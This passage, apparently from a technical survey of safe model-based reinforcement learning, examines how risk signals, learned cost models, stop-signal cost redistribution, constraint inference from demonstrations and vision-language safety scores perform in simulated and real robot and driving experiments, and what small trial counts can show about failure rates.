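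An adaptive κ can compensate if disagreement is too small everywhere, but it can't fully correct a gap that grows with the length of the plan. Singh rescaled the disagreement separately for each length. This corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation but left too many beyond two, and search is most likely to find those large errors.

Agents that learn from images may have a worse problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts in Dreamer-type world models on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its usual level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The imagined robot had drifted into familiar situations that the real robot would not have reached. Raising κ hardly helps, because the uncertainty it multiplies has almost disappeared.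 The rollouts also overestimated reward, though Berger and colleagues did not measure safety cost.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) likewise found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. This seriously limits its use as a safety penalty, because the agent most needs a warning in unfamiliar situations.

The second condition depends on what the models disagree about. Suppose that, for one plan, five models place a robot anywhere from 1 to 3 metres from the nearest obstacle, but all predict a cost of 0. For another plan, which passes close to a doorpost, their predicted positions differ by only 5 centimetres, but one model predicts a collision. A penalty on disagreement about position would favour the plan near the doorpost. LAMBDA and the robust cross-entropy planner compare the models' predicted costs, so they would treat only that plan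 as dangerous. Wang's results therefore aren't direct evidence against these two methods, although comparing costs doesn't help if no model predicts the collision.

CAP's bound treats every error in the predicted state as if it could lead to the highest possible cost, which makes the bound valid but also very conservative. In HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, and fast running is probably harder to predict than slow running, so uncertainty and cost may rise together. In Wang's arena, they were almost unrelated. If the penalty does cause collisions there, an adaptive κ would lead to more of them, because each collision would raise κ and strengthen the penalty.

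### Checking a signal before using it

Wang proposes that designers check a risk signal against recorded outcomes before a planner uses it, and reject it if its correlation with real violations is weaker than 0.3 or its AUROC is below 0.65. Model uncertainty fails both tests in the arena, with a correlation of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.60. The collision predictor's AUROC is 0.97. If a signal passes, Wang recommends using the smallest weight that meets the safety target and continuing to check the signal during use.

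The check takes little work if the designer already has records of violations, but the thresholds come from one task. The check also needs to change when the agent already has a cost model. The uncertainty penalty is then supposed to show where that model is wrong, so the designer should compare the penalty with recorded cost minus predicted cost. A signal could be almost unrelated to collisions in general and still identify the few that the cost model misses.

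A designer should also test the signal on plans that the planner has selected, because the margins that Thind and colleagues studied looked reliable on random settings but failed on the ones the optimiser chose. Their remedy calibrates the margin on solutions the optimiser chooses. It has the optimiser solve 300 new problems, checks each solution in a simulator, and certifies the margin if at most 19 solutions break the constraint. This is meant to keep the chance of a violation to at most 12%. Across the 22 certified margins they tested on further problems, the highest violation rate was 5%.

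Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. Without a simulator, a robot would have to carry out hundreds of its planner's choices and record the violations. The certificate covers only the models and planner that produced those choices, so an agent that retrains its models after every episode would need a new certificate each time.

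## Do the methods work on robots and without a simulator's cost signal?

In Safety Gym, the simulator tracks the position of every hazard, so it can label each unsafe step correctly and automatically. A physical robot has no such signal, so someone has to decide which moments were unsafe, and the cost model learns any mistakes in those labels.

People can label costs in recordings by hand. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, did this for a robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They steered the arm through 200 trips of 80 steps each, which gave 16,000 labelled steps for one task on a 25-centimetre square of table. Every step from the moment the arm touched an obstacle until the obstacle stopped moving got a cost of 1. They included 50 trips with collisions because the cost model needs examples of them.

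An engineer who can measure the scene may not need safety labels. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules to keep a real robot safe while it learns. Such rules are better suited to avoiding walls and table edges than to preventing sweets from falling out of a bag.

### Stop signals

A supervisor can press a stop button far more easily than rate every step. But a stop gives only one label per trip, and the mistake may have come several seconds earlier. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread that label over the steps before it:

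1. Cut each recorded trip at its first unsafe step and give the trip a total cost of 1. Safe trips have a total of 0.
2. Train a recurrent network to predict this total from the part of the trip seen so far.
3. Set the cost of each step to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. Add any remainder to the last step, so that the costs add up to the trip's total.

Suppose a car's trip ends in a stop after five steps, and the predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The steps get costs of 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last step also gets the remaining 0.1. The third step, when the car pulled out, has the highest cost.

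Because the totals stay the same, the same policies meet the budget and the same policy is optimal. Gelo and colleagues prove that this holds however inaccurate the network is. The theorem covers even a network that always predicts 0, which leaves the whole cost on the last step, so it shows only that spreading the cost does no harm. The proof also assumes undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost 50 steps earlier increases its weight by about 65%, which changes the total.

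The evidence that spreading the cost helps comes from simulated highway driving and a simulated robot arm. For each task, Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes from policies that ignored safety, then trained a model-free agent on the recordings. A world model's cost model could learn from the same step-by-step costs. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold, well below the rates for agents trained on the raw stop labels or on a classifier's output. On the highway, the reward was not significantly lower than without a constraint, but with so few training runs the test could easily have missed a real loss.

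In these experiments, a program rather than a person stopped the run when the car came too close to another vehicle or the arm entered a forbidden sphere. To imitate human error, the team moved the stops by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the labels, and the method performed better than the alternatives under these errors. Real supervisors may also overlook the same kind of danger every time, which random flips don't imitate.

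The method introduces its own error because the network learns what tends to come before a stop, not what causes it. If most of the recorded crashes happened in the rain, the network will assign a high cost to the step at which rain begins, even if the driver did nothing wrong there. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their costs identify risky situations rather than the actions that make them risky.

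People can also compare behaviours and explain their preferences. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses such judgements and trains its policies entirely inside a learned world model, so they enter no real unsafe states during training. In a driving task, by comparison, a model-free agent spent about 50,000 training steps on the grass. The world model still needs recordings to learn from, and the absence of real unsafe states applies only to policy training, not to collecting those recordings.

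### Limits inferred from safe demonstrations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn what is forbidden from demonstrations without any violations. They assume that a demonstrator who passes up reward probably has a reason, like a forklift driver in a hurry who always goes round an apparently empty patch of floor. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the actions at random, and predicts the outcome of both the original and the varied actions. If a variation is predicted to earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the method assumes that it breaks an unknown constraint. It trains a network to classify the states along that variation as unsafe and the demonstrated states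 as safe.

If the demonstrator's behaviour was the best possible within the constraint and the predictions are exact, any behaviour with a higher predicted reward must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they treat a higher predicted reward as a sign of a violation, not proof.

In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT predicted the unsafe regions more accurately on average than ICSDICE, an earlier method. The area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, although ICSDICE also had recordings that could include violations. On five simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. One four-legged robot had 15 unsafe steps per 1,000 with CF-KKT's constraint,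 compared with 82 with ICSDICE's, and earned slightly more reward. On three of the five robots, the safer policies earned less reward.

The constraint network was the only part of the method that used no unsafe data. The team then removed the transitions that the network marked as unsafe from a set of recordings and trained each policy on the rest. The recordings probably included violations, since otherwise there would have been no reason to filter them.

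CF-KKT needs a known reward, and it can infer a false constraint from any inefficiency in a demonstration. For example, if a driver takes a longer route to pass the coffee machine, the network can learn that the shorter route is forbidden. A related method made a milder error in a test where it was given the form of the constraint and had to estimate only one number. It placed the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3, which ruled out almost a full unit of safe ground. Zhang and colleagues link the error to demonstrations that fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

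The method can also miss a danger. If nobody in the recordings had a reason to go near the stairs, no higher-reward variation of the recorded behavior leads there, so the network has no evidence that the stairs are dangerous.

### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can rate how safe a scene is without any recorded accidents. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave one, Qwen-VL-8B, the view from a car's front camera and the car's speed, and it returned a safety score α between 0 and 1. The instructions assigned 1 to an empty road, 0.3 to a red light and at most 0.1 to an imminent crash. Qwen-VL-8B scores the recorded data once, and a DreamerV3 world model learns to predict the scores, so the car doesn't need the vision-language model while driving.

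The score controls how strongly the policy learns from reward. Each training example has the weight

(ε + (1 − ε)α) × exp(βA),

where A is how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice, β sets how much that matters, and ε is a small minimum. With ε = 0.1, an example from an empty road keeps its full weight, while one with a score of 0.2 keeps 28% of it. The score depends on the scene and not on the action, so it can't show whether braking is safer than overtaking. For that the agent still relies on a cost from the simulator, which combines collision risk, time to collision, closeness to other vehicles and leaving the lane.

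The team tested the agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table compares the agent with a version that used the same cost limit but no scores.

| Task | Cost without scores | Cost with scores | Trips completed with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | 21.6 | 18.8 | 20% |
| Lane merge | 2.6 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Left turn | 3.8 | 1.8 | 52% |
| Navigation | 46.4 | 42.1 | 1% |
| Right turn | 3.7 | 2.8 | 19% |
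| Roundabout | 4.1 | 3.7 | 8% |

Cost fell on every task, but most reductions were small. The largest in percentage terms, on left turns, was less than the standard deviation of cost for the version without scores. The car also rarely reached its destination. On right turns, a standard offline method that ignores cost completed 60% of trips at a cost of 2.0, so it was safer and more useful there.

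The scores were least reliable in crashes. They generally fell as the simulator's cost rose, but could stay high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues give two reasons besides the model's limits. The recordings came from skilled agents that rarely crashed, and in many of the crashes another car hit them from behind, which a front camera can't show. A stronger model might recognise more accidents, but not those outside the camera's view. The team capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeded 0.9, so the labels still depended on the simulator in the most dangerous cases.

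### SafeDojo: collision costs for robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate." *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a policy inside a world model built from Wan 2.2, a video generator. From one starting image, the policy produces 16 different attempts. The world model predicts a video of each, and a classifier estimates from the frames whether the task is succeeding. At each step, a separate network, the safety head, predicts the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle.

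The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The method compares rewards and costs within the group of attempts and makes the better attempts more likely. A Lagrange multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2. This limit differs from a limit on total cost. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the limit. The paper notes that meeting this limit in imagination doesn't show that the robot meets a cost budget in use.

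All the unsafe examples came from simulation. The team used 1,500 simulated trips for each of four task groups, and half of those trips had collisions. It added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt the policy to real robots.

In the next table, safe success means completing the task without touching the obstacle. At level I, the obstacle is near the object the robot must handle. At level II, it is further away but in the robot's path, and no method was trained on that arrangement. The real-robot figures come from five tasks on Franka arms, with ten trials per task for each method.

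| Method | Success, level I (simulated) | Safe success, level I (simulated) | Safe success, level II (simulated) | Success, real robot | Safe success, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (OpenVLA-OFT) | 52% | 39% | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| Imitation with a barrier-function filter (AEGIS) | 32% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 16% |
| Model-free training with a cost limit (SafeVLA) | 54% | 45% | 50% | 40% | 36% |
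| World model without a safety cost (WMPO) | 61% | 45% | 46% | 52% | 18% |
| World model without a safety cost (WoVR) | 51% | 38% | 44% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 50% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, SafeDojo's advantage comes mostly from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 level I tasks, SafeDojo hit an obstacle in 27% of episodes and SafeVLA in 29%. At level II, SafeDojo collided more often than SafeVLA, in 26% of episodes against 24%. With the filter, the robot collided least often at level I, in about 19% of episodes, but it finished only a third of its tasks.

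The hardware results favour SafeDojo much more clearly. It completed 38 of 50 trials and touched the box in three of those, while WoVR completed 33 and touched the box in 22. SafeDojo completed 35 trials without touching the box, and SafeVLA completed 18. If the trials were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The published results don't include how often the arm hit the box in failed trials.

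It is less clear how much of this comes from the learned cost. The team removed the safety head in only one simulated task, where safe success fell from 48% to 38%. On the same task, safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training has only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves little time to correct a bad starting value. The safety head separated contact from no contact well in held-out simulated data, but the paper reports no such test on real images. The safety labels also record only whether contact occurs, not how hard it is.

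### From recordings to learning on a real arm

FOSP also learns from recordings first, then continues learning on the physical robot. It builds on SafeDreamer and adds a network that predicts whether the policy will break a constraint later. Training favours reward where a violation is unlikely and reducing cost where one is likely.

After this first stage, the agent freezes its policy and starts training a second one. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the agent usually picks the action with the higher estimated reward minus estimated cost, after scaling both to a common range. If the estimates are right, this reduces the damage a new policy does when it performs badly at first.

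In simulation, this second stage improved both cost and reward. On PointGoal2 with camera images, cost fell from 7.5 to 0.23 and reward rose from 8.1 to 13.5. With mostly safe recordings, the agent earned high rewards but often broke the constraint, and with mostly unsafe ones it became too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to poor cost predictions from unbalanced data.

The tests on the real arm used three tasks that were not in the 200 recorded trips, one with obstacles of a new shape, one with a target of a new shape, and one with more obstacles. The table gives totals across the three tasks, with 20 tests per task at each stage.

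| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before further learning | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| During | 24 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| After | 35 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

The drop from 32 collisions to 14 is too large to be due to chance, so the arm learned to avoid unfamiliar obstacles. But it still hit one in almost a quarter of the final tests. Cao and colleagues describe the learning as safe, although the arm hit an obstacle in 25 of the 60 tests run during training. SOOPER's race car, by contrast, stayed within its average cost budget throughout training.

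### What a few dozen trials can show

A few trials can reveal a large difference between two methods, but they can't establish that a robot rarely fails. If a robot completes ten trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 20 collision-free trials the upper bound is 14%, and after 50 it is about 6%. FOSP's 14 collisions in 60 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 35%.

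A team would need about 3,000 collision-free trials to show that a robot collides in fewer than one trial in 1,000. At two minutes each, those trials take 100 hours, and the team has to start over whenever it retrains the policy.

These calculations also assume that the trials resemble the robot's later work. In SafeDojo's real-robot tests, the obstacle was always a box between the object and its destination, and only contact with that box counted as unsafe. A trial could still have counted as a safe success if the arm had knocked over a nearby glass.
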